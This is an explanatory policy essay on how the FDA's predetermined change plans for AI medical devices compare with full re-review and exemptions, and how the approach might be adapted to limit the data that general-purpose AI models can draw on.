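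Requiring a full review of every new input would also cause harm. The FDA has authorised 1,450 AI devices since 1995. If each needed five new applications a year, the agency would receive 7,250 applications annually. Hospitals would wait longer for software that works with better scanners, and some manufacturers might stop supporting new equipment. These delays could harm patients more than the reviews helped them.

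Change plans avoid most of the repeated applications because the agency reviews the testing method once. For ten similar scanners, a manufacturer could need one review instead of ten, which mainly saves paperwork and waiting time. The manufacturer must still test the model with each scanner unless it can justify testing several together.

According to the Congressional Research Service, several types of AI radiology device have been candidates for exemption from review. An exemption would save more than a change plan, but the agency could no longer check the tests in advance. A change plan seems a better compromise for fixed models, since they can behave unexpectedly when the images change.

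Plans work only for changes that someone can foresee and describe. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes, and a manufacturer that wants to add others to its plan generally needs a new application. Plans are therefore much better suited to a program that reads one kind of scan than to a language model that accepts almost any document. As of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) requested comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

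A plan for a general-purpose model could group data by the harm it might enable. A developer could add weather records without further tests, run automated tests before adding a feed of software flaws, and seek a new review before connecting a restricted collection of pathogen research. The tests would also have to cover combinations of data, because two sources that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, researchers identified some Netflix subscribers by matching anonymized film ratings with public reviews.

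Such a plan would also need limits on how good the data can become. The FDA's skin-lesion example sets a minimum standard for the camera because poor images can lead to a wrong diagnosis. With satellite images of military bases, images that are too sharp or too recent may be the greater danger. A company that analyses them could get approval for images at least two weeks old, with pixels no smaller than one metre, and seek a new review before offering anything sharper or newer.
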